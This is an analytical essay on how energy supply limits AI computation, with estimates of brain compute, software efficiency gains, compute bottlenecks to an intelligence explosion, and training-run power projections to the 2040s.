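An energy shortage limits computation, but it limits machine intelligence only as far as intelligence depends on computation. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thought does not require much energy. Developers have also cut the computation needed for a given AI result roughly threefold a year. It is unclear whether they could keep doing so if computation stopped growing, because they find better methods partly by running experiments that use computation.

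### What a brain computes

Neurons do not carry out floating-point operations, so a brain's speed in FLOP/s has to be estimated indirectly. Some estimates start from energy, and Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* describes two. In 1989 Ralph Merkle assumed that the brain has 10 watts available for signals, and that a signal uses 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules each time it jumps between two gaps in a nerve fibre's insulation. That allows 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second. Merkle took this to be about the number of operations at synapses and arrived at 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second.

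In Karlheinz Meier's calculation, the brain's 10¹¹ neurons each fire about once a second, using 10⁻¹⁰ joules each time, and its 10¹⁵ synapses each receive about one signal a second, using 10⁻¹⁴ joules per signal. The neurons use 10 watts in total and the synapses another 10, which adds up to the brain's 20 watts. The synapses together handle about 10¹⁵ signals a second.

Other estimates count the operations a computer would need to imitate the brain, which depend on the level of detail. The Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 1.2 million FLOP to simulate one second. Applied to each of about 8 × 10¹⁴ synapses, it needs about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Izhikevich's simpler model, applied once to each neuron, needs 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 700,000.

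The table converts these and other figures into power, using Sharma's cautious value of 10¹² operations per joule for AI hardware in 2024.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per nerve signal (Merkle) | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ | 10 watts to 10 kilowatts |
| Signals at synapses (Meier) | 10¹⁵ | 1 kilowatt |
| Simple model of every neuron | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 kilowatts |
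| Reproducing what a brain does (Kurzweil) | 10¹⁶ | 10 kilowatts |
| Median of the estimates AI Impacts collected | 10¹⁸ | 1 megawatt |
| Detailed model of every synapse | 10²¹ | 1 gigawatt |
| Sandberg's range "to be on the safe side" | 10²² to 10²⁵ | 10 gigawatts to 10 terawatts |

A signal at a synapse may correspond to several floating-point operations, so the second row could easily be ten times too low. Even so, for the figures up to 10¹⁸, a single data centre could run a large number of such machines. Only at the figures in the last two rows would one artificial mind be a problem for the power grid, and both include a great deal of detail or caution that thinking may not require.

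The true requirement could also be far lower than any of them. Sandberg cites work by Monteforte and Wolf on a simple neuron model, in which the network loses about one bit of information each time a neuron fires. With 10¹¹ neurons firing once a second, the brain would lose 10¹¹ bits a second. Erasing bits at that rate at the Landauer limit takes 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, nearly 10¹¹ times less than the brain uses.

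Sandberg concludes that the brain's energy use proves only that a system this efficient can exist. Other systems might do the same mental work far more or far less efficiently. Artificial neural networks routinely use operations, such as inverting a large matrix, that neurons can't do locally. They also learn to recognise objects in an afternoon, while a baby takes months. These comparisons make the machines look somewhat better than they are, because the domains are narrow and the machines may use far more data. One system he cites learned analogies from 1.6 billion snippets of text, which is more than any child hears.

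The brain therefore shows that human-level thought is possible on about 20 watts. It may be possible on less, and we can infer little from the brain about how much power the first machines to reach that level will use.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is computation adjusted for better software. If a new training method gets the same result as an old one from a third of the operations, a machine using it has three times the effective compute. Writing A for this software factor extends the identity for computation:

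effective compute per second = power × η × A

Improvements in software can therefore replace growth in power, just as improvements in chips can.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compiles estimates of how fast A grows. For pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text, it cites a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others that estimated a threefold gain a year. For the whole process of building a model, Parker Whitfill and others estimated a 3.5-fold gain a year, and a 2026 estimate by Ho was tenfold. The computation needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on its original training objective fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, or 2.5-fold a year.

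All of these concern training. For running a finished model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate based on the price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of better hardware, it puts the fall in computation needed at 3.2-fold a year. This estimate comes from a small set of models over a short period, so the paper pools it with three training estimates and gets 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

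The next table combines several of these rates with the trends for leading AI supercomputers.

| Yearly software gain | Yearly growth in effective compute | Energy elasticity of effective compute | Time for software alone to give a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5-fold | 0.76 | Never |
| 1.5-fold | 3.8-fold | 0.52 | 5.7 years |
| 2.5-fold | 6.3-fold | 0.38 | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | 7.5-fold | 0.34 | 2.1 years |
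| 10-fold | 25-fold | 0.22 | 1 year |

At a threefold gain, energy use rises by about a third of a per cent for each one per cent rise in effective compute. The elasticity measured against raw computation, 0.76, therefore greatly overstates how closely the energy use of these machines follows what they can do. (Their power demand still doubles every year in every row, because developers use the software gains to build better models instead of saving electricity.)

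In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh (2016) doubts that a given amount of effective compute provides very much capability. Adapting an idea from the writer Vernor Vinge, he argues that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He also expects diminishing returns. For example, if a machine first improves its intelligence by half, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before, its intelligence never exceeds double its starting level.

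Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score. The score has risen almost in proportion to the logarithm of training computation over many orders of magnitude. They estimate that each tenfold increase in computation adds about 15 points (6.5 times the natural logarithm of 10). Returns have so far diminished in the sense that each step of 15 points takes ten times as much computation as the last, but not in Walsh's sense, because the gain from each tenfold increase has not been shrinking. Walsh himself points out that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it.

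If software kept improving threefold a year, developers could gain 15 points about every two years without more power or more efficient chips. But part of the measured software gain may depend on training runs getting larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who find that pretraining improves 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Over ten years, those rates compound to about 9,500-fold and 58-fold. A lasting energy shortage could therefore slow progress in software as well as hardware.

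### Can software add twelve orders of magnitude?

Forethought, a research group, estimates that better software could eventually multiply effective compute by about 10¹², compared with the factor of about 200 that may remain in ordinary chips. The group labels its work a rough note.

1. A human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. If the jump in training computation from GPT-4 to GPT-6 matches the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, GPT-6 takes 10²⁹ FLOP. If its operations are only as useful as the brain's, it learns 10⁵ times less efficiently than a person.
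3. The brain is not the limit either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, the quality of what they learn from could be much higher, and evolution is a blind search that had to work with living cells. Forethought takes another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for this from an estimate by Davidson and Houlden. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

The first step depends on uncertain estimates of the brain's computation. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so 10²⁴ FLOP implies a brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. With the AI Impacts median of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a lifetime of learning takes 10²⁷ FLOP, and the gap in the second step shrinks from five orders of magnitude to two. The second step also assigns more room for improvement when GPT-6 is assumed to use more computation, regardless of what it learns from that computation. Forethought concedes that each of GPT-6's operations might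 be more or less useful than a brain's.

Most of the total comes from the third step, for which there is no working example. If software improved by a factor of 10¹², learning as much as a person does in a lifetime would take 10¹⁷ FLOP. One H100 chip at its peak speed could do that in less than two minutes. With an improvement of 10⁹, the low end of the range, it would take about a day. Neither improvement is known to be impossible, but the brain is not evidence for either, because both go well beyond what it does.

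The estimate applies only to training, and the computation needed to run a trained model may not fall nearly as far. At the present rate of threefold a year, the full gain of twelve orders of magnitude would take about 25 years. Such gains matter for a near-term Singularity only if AI speeds up the research that produces them.

### Experiments as a bottleneck

AI has begun to contribute to that research. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system based on a language model, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. If such contributions grow, software could improve faster and faster on a fixed number of chips, with hardly any extra power. This is called a software intelligence explosion. The main objection is that researchers need computation to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI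 used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent.

Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function, a formula for the output that a combination of inputs can produce. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies a standard one to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is the computation used for research, L is the amount of thinking that people and AI systems put into that research, and α is the weight on computation. The substitution parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is above zero, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of computation. If ρ is below zero, the shortage eventually sets a maximum speed.

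Suppose K and L both start at 1, α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero because its exponent is negative. That leaves only αK^ρ in the brackets, which equals 0.5, so Y approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32. An unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would therefore speed up progress by a factor of about 30 at most. The next table gives the speed for smaller increases in thinking.

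| ρ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

The maximum pace of research is proportional to K. Once research gets close to that maximum, doubling its pace takes twice the computation and, with chips of the same efficiency, twice the energy. The linear relation would then apply to the pace of research itself.

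In a post that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI expects this to happen early. It admits that nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research, but argues that inputs in other industries often complement each other. It cites an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing that is equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI thinks a ρ that low would end the acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

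Forethought gives several reasons for thinking that ρ is closer to zero in AI research. The manufacturing estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Long-run estimates of ρ tend to be higher, because industries have had time to find new ways to use a plentiful input, and fast AI systems might reorganise their research within weeks. Finally, a single route to better AI that avoids the bottleneck would be enough, such as smaller experiments, better-designed ones or a method that needs few experiments.

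Another argument is that K should measure experiments rather than computation, because experiments are what researchers need, and software that is twice as efficient lets them run twice as many with the same computation. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter. But the number of those the world could run fell over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips, and software progress did not slow down. This is fairly good evidence that large experiments are not the only bottleneck, though progress might have been faster with more of them.

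Forethought also considers a maximum speed below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, after talking with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. This argument is weaker because it infers ρ from a guess about what ρ is supposed to predict. Forethought settles on a range of −0.2 to 0 for ρ and estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute rises by a factor of 100,000 within a year on existing hardware.

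Within that range, the table suggests that ρ matters before thinking has grown by about five orders of magnitude, which is when Forethought says it starts to make much difference. With 1,000 times the thinking, research is already three times as fast with ρ at 0 as with ρ at −0.2. The weight α matters too, although Forethought treats it as less important and fixes it at 0.5. With ρ at −0.2, changing α to 0.3 raises the maximum from 32 to about 410, and changing it to 0.7 lowers the maximum to 6.

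### Attempts to measure the bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate ρ from the behaviour of AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. If companies can easily replace researchers with computation, they should have responded by buying much more computing per employee. The data consist of 27 yearly observations across OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

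They report the elasticity of substitution, σ, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ, so a σ above 1 corresponds to a positive ρ. The estimate of σ is 2.58 when measured against raw computation, which makes ρ about 0.6 and means there is no bottleneck. The estimate is −0.10 when measured against the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking without extra experiments achieves nothing.

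The data are not enough to choose between the two results. No company in the sample publishes its research computing, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same company and year implies that it was nine times training computing. The assumption especially weakens the second result because, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, it makes the number of large experiments constant. Once they control for training computing, the only remaining variation is in staff numbers. Cunningham and colleagues, a team that includes both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

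Tadepalli's 2026 model takes its σ of 0.61, equivalent to a ρ of −0.64, from an Epoch AI model. But this σ describes how far AI can replace people across research tasks, and Tadepalli's model leaves out computation for experiments. In this model, an explosion requires that AI take over the remaining research tasks quickly enough and that the research each unit of computation yields grow faster than new ideas get harder to find. The second condition is only narrowly met, because each doubling of research effort yields an estimated 1.07 doublings of efficiency and the threshold is 1.

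Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about software efficiency matters more than everything else in the model combined. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They estimate, from engineers' reports of their own productivity, that the figure is now about 9 per cent and rising. They also list power among the things that could limit growth in computing, on which software progress has depended so far.

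### Nordhaus's economic tests

Nordhaus (2015) asks the same question about the whole economy in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, and defines a Singularity as the point at which economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. He argues that cheap computing cannot bring this about by itself, because production also takes labour, energy and materials, and consumers need physical goods such as food. The outcome depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between information and everything else. If σ is above 1, producers shift towards information as it gets cheaper, and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, the scarce inputs take a growing share of costs, and further improvements in computing eventually stop mattering for growth.

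The acceleration can be slow to appear. With a σ of 1.25 and information capital that becomes 10 per cent more productive each year, growth in his simulation takes about 70 years to go "off the charts".

Nordhaus derived seven signs of an approaching Singularity and looked for them in US data.

| Sign | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods that get cheaper fastest | Shifts in spending slowed growth in consumption by up to 0.1 per cent a year | Negative |
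| Productivity growth accelerates | Slight decline from 1949 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Yearly fall slowed from 1.5 per cent in the 1990s to 0.5 | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Capital grew slightly more slowly than output | Negative |
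| Information takes a growing share of all capital | Up from 4.6 per cent in 1960 to 10.1 in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth accelerates | Down from 2.0 per cent a year in the 1990s to 1.1 | Negative |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. If the trend since 2000 continued in a straight line, capital's share would reach that level around 2100. The information share, which is the sum of his figures for information-processing equipment and intellectual property, would take more than a century to get that high. Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity "is not near", but called this tentative and suggested repeating the tests as new data came in.

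Nordhaus's tests are better at showing that a Singularity had not begun by 2014 than at predicting when one might begin. Linear extrapolation works poorly here because, in his own model, the process stays slow for decades and then speeds up. He also notes that housing or measurement errors may explain much of the rise in capital's share, so even the positive results are doubtful.

A journal version followed in 2021, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites it for the same conclusion, that growth of 20 per cent is at least 100 years away. Nobody seems to have published a rerun with data from the AI boom. In Nordhaus's model, growth speeds up without limit, but output stays finite at every date. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which the economy generates the data that automates its own tasks, and output itself becomes unbounded in finite time even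 though extra data brings diminishing returns. This model does not rely on Nordhaus's assumptions that the productivity of capital grows at a fixed rate set outside the model and that capital substitutes easily for labour. If the newer model is right, a low σ in past data is weaker evidence against a Singularity than Nordhaus thought.

On energy, Nordhaus sides with the optimists. He compares ENIAC with a desktop computer that performs 10¹³ operations per second on 75 watts, and concludes that the energy needed per operation has fallen by a factor of about 10¹³. He says resource use per unit of output can, in theory, fall as fast as output grows. The desktop figure looks too high, since it implies 1.3 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, about 30 times what the most efficient supercomputer achieved in late 2013. The improvement would still be enormous after correcting it.

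His reasoning about scarce inputs also suggests a way to test whether energy is becoming the input that limits computing. If it were, energy's share of the cost of computing should rise as chips get cheaper. Current estimates of that share for large AI data centres are only about 8 to 15 per cent.

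## What Singularity forecasts become when energy is counted

Counting energy changes little in forecasts of radical change before 2030, but it matters much more for forecasts that need computing to keep growing at its present pace into the 2040s. If one AI training run can use up to a tenth of the world's data-centre electricity, energy will start to slow the growth of the largest runs between about 2031 and 2034. By the mid-2040s, growth at today's pace would need all the energy humanity uses, even if chips had reached the likely efficiency limit of conventional technology.

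### One training run in 2035

Sharma puts the largest training run of 2026 at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, his value for real workloads, the run takes 3 × 10¹⁴ joules (83 gigawatt-hours), about as much electricity as Estonia uses in four days. He fits a line to twelve leading models since 2012 and finds that computation has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Nine more years at that rate would multiply it by about 80,000.

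The energy for the 2035 run is then 83 gigawatt-hours times 80,000, divided by the gain in efficiency. The table compares it with the roughly 28,000 terawatt-hours of electricity the world used in 2024. (Data centres used 415 terawatt-hours that year, which the International Energy Agency puts at 1.5 per cent of the total.)

| Efficiency | Energy for one run in 2035 | Share of 2024 world electricity | Average power if the run lasts a year |
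|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6,700 TWh | 24% | 760 GW |
| Rises 1.3-fold a year | 630 TWh | 2.3% | 72 GW |
| Rises 1.4-fold a year | 320 TWh | 1.2% | 37 GW |

If world electricity use keeps rising by 1,100 terawatt-hours a year until 2035, the three shares fall to about 17, 1.6 and 0.8 per cent. A shorter run needs more power for the same energy, so a six-month run would double the figures in the last column.

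Sharma's starting efficiency looks about right for 2026, though it would have been too high for 2024. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024, reports that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run lasted 72 days on hardware rated at 27 megawatts, so it achieved at least 2.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, a quarter of Sharma's value. Two years of better chips and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would raise that to about 8 × 10¹¹.

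The International Energy Agency expects all data centres to use 1,200 terawatt-hours in 2035, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*. The smallest figure in the table, 320 terawatt-hours for a single run, is over a quarter of that. If efficiency rises 1.4-fold a year, the energy for the largest run grows 2.5-fold a year and passes a tenth of all data-centre electricity in 2034. Epoch AI expects larger runs sooner. Its projected run for 2030 would use about 31 terawatt-hours, and at its growth rates the largest run would reach a tenth of all data-centre electricity in 2031.

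### Sharma's three scenarios

Sharma projects training runs to 2035 at three growth rates. The "current" rate continues his fitted trend of 3.5-fold a year. The "better" rate, 4.2-fold a year, is a published estimate for the period since deep learning took off. He treats the "optimistic" rate, tenfold a year, as a stress test prompted by announcements such as Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners for 10 gigawatts of AI computing by 2029.

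He then splits the growth between energy and efficiency. He assumes that the energy for a run could rise by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in nine years, and efficiency has to supply the rest. The last two columns convert the increases he needs into yearly rates.

| Scenario | Size of the 2035 run | Efficiency growth needed with 100 times the energy | With 1,000 times the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 2 × 10³¹ FLOP | 2.1-fold a year | 1.6-fold a year |
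| Better | 10³² FLOP | 2.5-fold a year | 1.9-fold a year |
| Optimistic | 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP | 6.0-fold a year | 4.6-fold a year |

The efficiency of AI hardware has been growing 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year, which is slower than any of the three scenarios requires. Sharma still considers Current and Better feasible. He says that Current needs only the kind of progress seen between Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their successor, Rubin, but in his table Rubin has a lower peak efficiency at 4 bits (2.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule against 4 × 10¹³). He attributes Rubin's advantage to faster memory and networking but doesn't quantify it. He also gives two different efficiencies for Current in 2035, 10¹³ FLOP per joule in one place and close to 10¹⁴ in another. With the lower value, a run would need 8,000 times the energy, well outside his range.

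With 1,000 times the energy, the Optimistic scenario would still need about 10¹⁸ operations per joule. That is over 200 times the estimated ceiling for conventional chips, even at 4-bit precision. Sharma himself says the scenario approaches the thermodynamic limit.

Sharma describes the 100- to 1,000-fold rise in energy as consistent with the International Energy Agency's projection, extended to 2035. But the agency projects that the electricity use of all data centres will grow only about 2.5-fold between 2025 and 2035. A single run's use could still grow 100- to 1,000-fold if it took a larger share of the total. In 2026 a run uses less than 0.02 per cent of data-centre electricity. A hundredfold rise would bring that to 0.7 per cent of the 2035 total, and a thousandfold rise to 7 per cent. Both are possible, but a run that already used 7 per cent would have little room for another such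 increase.

A more informative estimate keeps Sharma's energy range and lets efficiency follow its trend. Computation then grows 2.2- to 3.0-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold, and the largest run of 2035 is 1 to 3.5 years behind schedule. Energy limits would thus slow the growth of computation well before they stopped it.

### An outer bound

If a training run used all the primary energy humanity consumes in a year, about 620 × 10¹⁸ joules, on chips at the CMOS ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, it could perform about 3 × 10³⁶ operations. That is ten billion times the largest run of 2026. If the largest runs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, they would reach that size in about 18 years, by 2044.

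Ho and colleagues did a similar calculation for 16-bit operations, assuming slightly less energy, and got about 10³⁵. They concluded that energy limits allow far larger runs than today's, but that runs larger than this would probably require a radical change such as adiabatic computing.

The date depends on several assumptions, and the table changes one or two at a time.

| Assumption | Years from 2026 | Date |
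|---|---|---|
| Base case | 18 | 2044 |
| Computation grows 4.2-fold a year | 16 | 2042 |
| Computation grows 2.5-fold a year | 25 | 2051 |
| The largest run of 2026 is ten times bigger | 17 | 2043 |
| CMOS ceiling five times lower or higher | 17 or 20 | 2043 or 2046 |
| 16-bit operations instead of 4-bit | 16 | 2042 |
| Efficiency starts at 10¹² and rises 1.4-fold a year | 16 | 2042 |
| A run can use only 1% of the world's energy | 15 | 2041 |
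| The last two together | 11 | 2037 |
| Efficiency stays at 10¹² | 12 | 2038 |

Because growth is exponential, even large errors move the date by only a few years. The amount of energy matters least. Gurses gives world energy supply in 2025 as 600 × 10¹⁸ joules, and using that figure makes the date nine days earlier. Using his estimate that a unit of electricity takes 2.3 units of primary energy makes it eight months earlier. The growth rate of computation matters most, and it is also the assumption that energy shortages would change first.

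The 2037 date is more realistic than the 2044 one. No society would give all its energy to a single computation, and chips improving 1.4-fold a year would still be at about a tenth of the 4-bit ceiling in 2044. Even the 1 per cent in that row is about 1,700 terawatt-hours, more than the International Energy Agency expects all data centres to use in 2035.

Once a run reaches the bound, computation can grow no faster than the energy supply, which has doubled every 45 years. The largest runs have been doubling about every seven months. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) considers energy use growing by 15 per cent a year, the rate it gives for AI infrastructure. Humanity would then need the Sun's whole output in about 200 years, instead of 3,000 years at 1 per cent. The calculation applies AI's growth rate to all human energy use from the start. If only data centres' energy use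 grew that fast, it would take about 40 years to reach humanity's present consumption. Even with energy growing by 15 per cent a year, computation at the bound could double only about every 4.6 years.

Kurzweil's 2045 forecast, which covers all computing rather than one training run, far exceeds this bound. If CMOS chips reached their energy-efficiency ceiling, all the energy humanity uses would support about 10²⁹ operations per second, a millionth of the 10³⁵ he expects.

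### Electricity demand to 2050

Projections of training runs leave out how the rest of the economy responds. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI computing sector to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which simulates energy and land markets over several decades, and runs the model for the United States.

The model's computing sector sells computation and buys electricity. The amount of electricity it needs depends on γ, the energy used per FLOP, including cooling and other overheads. The model calculates demand for computation from economic growth, prices and two assumed elasticities. The income elasticity is the percentage change in demand when income rises by one per cent, and the price elasticity is the percentage change in demand when the price of computation rises by one per cent.

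With γ fixed, US AI data centres use about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 830 in 2050, a tenth of the country's electricity. Kim and colleagues compare this with two paths on which efficiency improves. On the rapid path, efficiency doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, and electricity use falls so low that they call the result implausible and keep it only as a stress test. On the slow path, efficiency rises by about 180 per cent a decade, and electricity use falls by less.

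In Kim and colleagues' model, income affects electricity use far more than price does. Setting the price elasticity at −0.2 or −1.2 instead of −0.7 changes electricity use by at most 5 per cent. Raising the income elasticity from 2.5 to 3.5 increases electricity use by about 150 per cent by mid-century, to roughly 2,100 terawatt-hours. On the slow path, growing demand overtakes efficiency at moderate income elasticities, but on the rapid path it does so only at very high ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that a higher electricity price would do little to restrain AI. But they chose the elasticities from studies of other digital services, so the result shows how sensitive the model is to its inputs and does not measure AI demand.

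Computation grows surprisingly slowly for a study of a world after artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people). With γ fixed, the rise from 420 to 830 terawatt-hours means that computation roughly doubles in twenty years, growing about 3.5 per cent a year.

This also explains the implausible result on the rapid path. Efficiency on that path doubles every 2.34 years, or increases 1.34-fold a year, which is plausible because Pilz and colleagues measured the same rate for leading AI supercomputers. But demand for computation grows too slowly to match it. For electricity use to grow by 3.5 per cent a year, computation would have to grow by about 39 per cent a year, which is still much slower than AI computing has grown recently.

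The study is useful for an economy in which AI spreads at an ordinary pace. A Singularity-style projection would need an income elasticity far above 3.5, or much faster income growth than GCAM assumes.

### Forecasts that already include power

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the research still needed includes models that predict when energy, chips, data and money will limit AI. Some forecasters have already included power in their forecasts, especially for the years to 2030.

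Epoch AI's 2024 analysis extrapolates fourfold annual growth in training computation to a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, 5,000 times the size of the Llama run. It projects that chips will be four times as efficient by then, that 8-bit arithmetic will double efficiency again, and that runs will last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times Llama's 27 megawatts, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

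Epoch AI then estimates how much power a developer could get. A single site might have 1 to 5 gigawatts. For a run spread over many US sites, it estimates 8 gigawatts, with a range from 2 to 45. This assumes that data-centre capacity could reach 90 gigawatts by 2030, that AI would have 30 of those, and that one company could put about a quarter of AI's share into a single run. Epoch AI identifies power as the first limit the trend is likely to meet. At the bottom of the range, the largest possible run is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the trend's projection, which amounts to a delay of about 20 months at fourfold annual growth.

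Later estimates for 2030 are similar. PYMNTS quotes a projection of 9 gigawatts, two million chips and $200 billion for the leading AI supercomputer. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reports a forecast of more than 4 gigawatts for a leading training run. Epoch AI contributed to both estimates, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts and says energy will probably not limit computing before the end of the decade.

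One reason for this confidence is that developers can split a training run between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* proposes using spare capacity at 23 existing gas plants. The outlook after 2030 is less certain, partly because of cost. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that the cost of leading models will reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

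AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, has AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates the computing and power this would need. The world's AI data centres grow from 9 gigawatts in 2024 to 62 in 2027, while their computing power grows nearly twelvefold. These figures imply an elasticity of 0.78, almost the same as the 0.76 for leading AI supercomputers. The leading company uses 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027, or 0.8 per cent of US generating capacity. Dean expects the supply of memory and advanced chip packaging, not power, to limit growth.

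Comparing AI's needs with all US generating capacity makes them look easier to meet than they are. Dean's total rises by 33 gigawatts in 2027. If five-sixths of that is in the United States, as his figures for the end of the year suggest, the country has to power about 27 gigawatts of new AI computing that year. That is nearly four times the most data-centre capacity its grid has ever connected in a year. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware* reports that the research firm Gartner expects slower growth than Dean does. Gartner forecasts that the electricity used by AI servers will rise by 47 per cent in 2027, from 175 to 258 terawatt-hours, while Dean's power requirement more than doubles.

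Even so, a power shortage would hardly change the scenario. If only half of the extra 33 gigawatts arrived, the world would have the equivalent of about 70 million H100 chips at the end of 2027 instead of 100 million, a delay of about five months on Dean's own curve. The leading company could make up some of that delay by taking a larger share of the world's computing, and it uses only 6 per cent of its own computing to run its AI researchers. AI 2027 depends mostly on how fast those researchers improve software, and there are stronger reasons to doubt the scenario than a shortage of electricity.

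Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), covers a longer period, following investment in chips and research through to the automation of jobs and economic growth. It includes a physical limit on the world's usable computing, 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, which is the CMOS ceiling multiplied by 1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. As the stock of computing Q approaches the limit L, the usable part is

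Q / (1 + Q/L)

so when Q equals L, half of it is usable. The limit stands for the heat the planet can get rid of, and it allows computers about 90 times as much energy as humanity now uses for everything. From Dean's figure for the end of 2026, growing 2.25-fold a year as he forecasts, the world's AI computing would take until about 2050 to get there.

*GATE* does not model the electricity supply separately. It makes rapid construction of computing capacity disproportionately expensive, which captures some of the effect of scarce power, but Epoch AI says that adding energy explicitly could substantially change the timing of AI's spread. Without that addition, *GATE* is more likely to overestimate growth in the 2030s than to underestimate it.

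### What slower computing does to capability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in computing would delay AI abilities. It measures ability by the time horizon, a statistic from the AI-testing organisation METR. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do a software task that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled every seven months.

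In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and software improves only when developers run experiments, which take computation too. Slower growth in computing therefore reduces progress twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. Once the growth rates have settled,

growth of time horizon = g × (1 + λ/β) × growth of computation

where g is the percentage rise in the time horizon from one per cent more effective compute, λ is the return on extra experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If these three stay constant, halving the growth of computing halves the growth of the time horizon.

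Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, which come in several sizes trained with the same methods. Within each family, the time horizon rose roughly as a power of training computation over about four orders of magnitude, although it levelled off somewhat at the top of that range. They do not consider the result decisive.

Under OpenAI's own spending plans, in which computing grows more slowly from about 2028, the model predicts that an AI able to complete month-long tasks 50 per cent of the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80 per cent of the time would arrive seven years later than it otherwise would. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. The slowdown in this example is financial. The IEA also regards finance as a risk, since data centres now cost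 too much for technology companies to fund from their own balance sheets.

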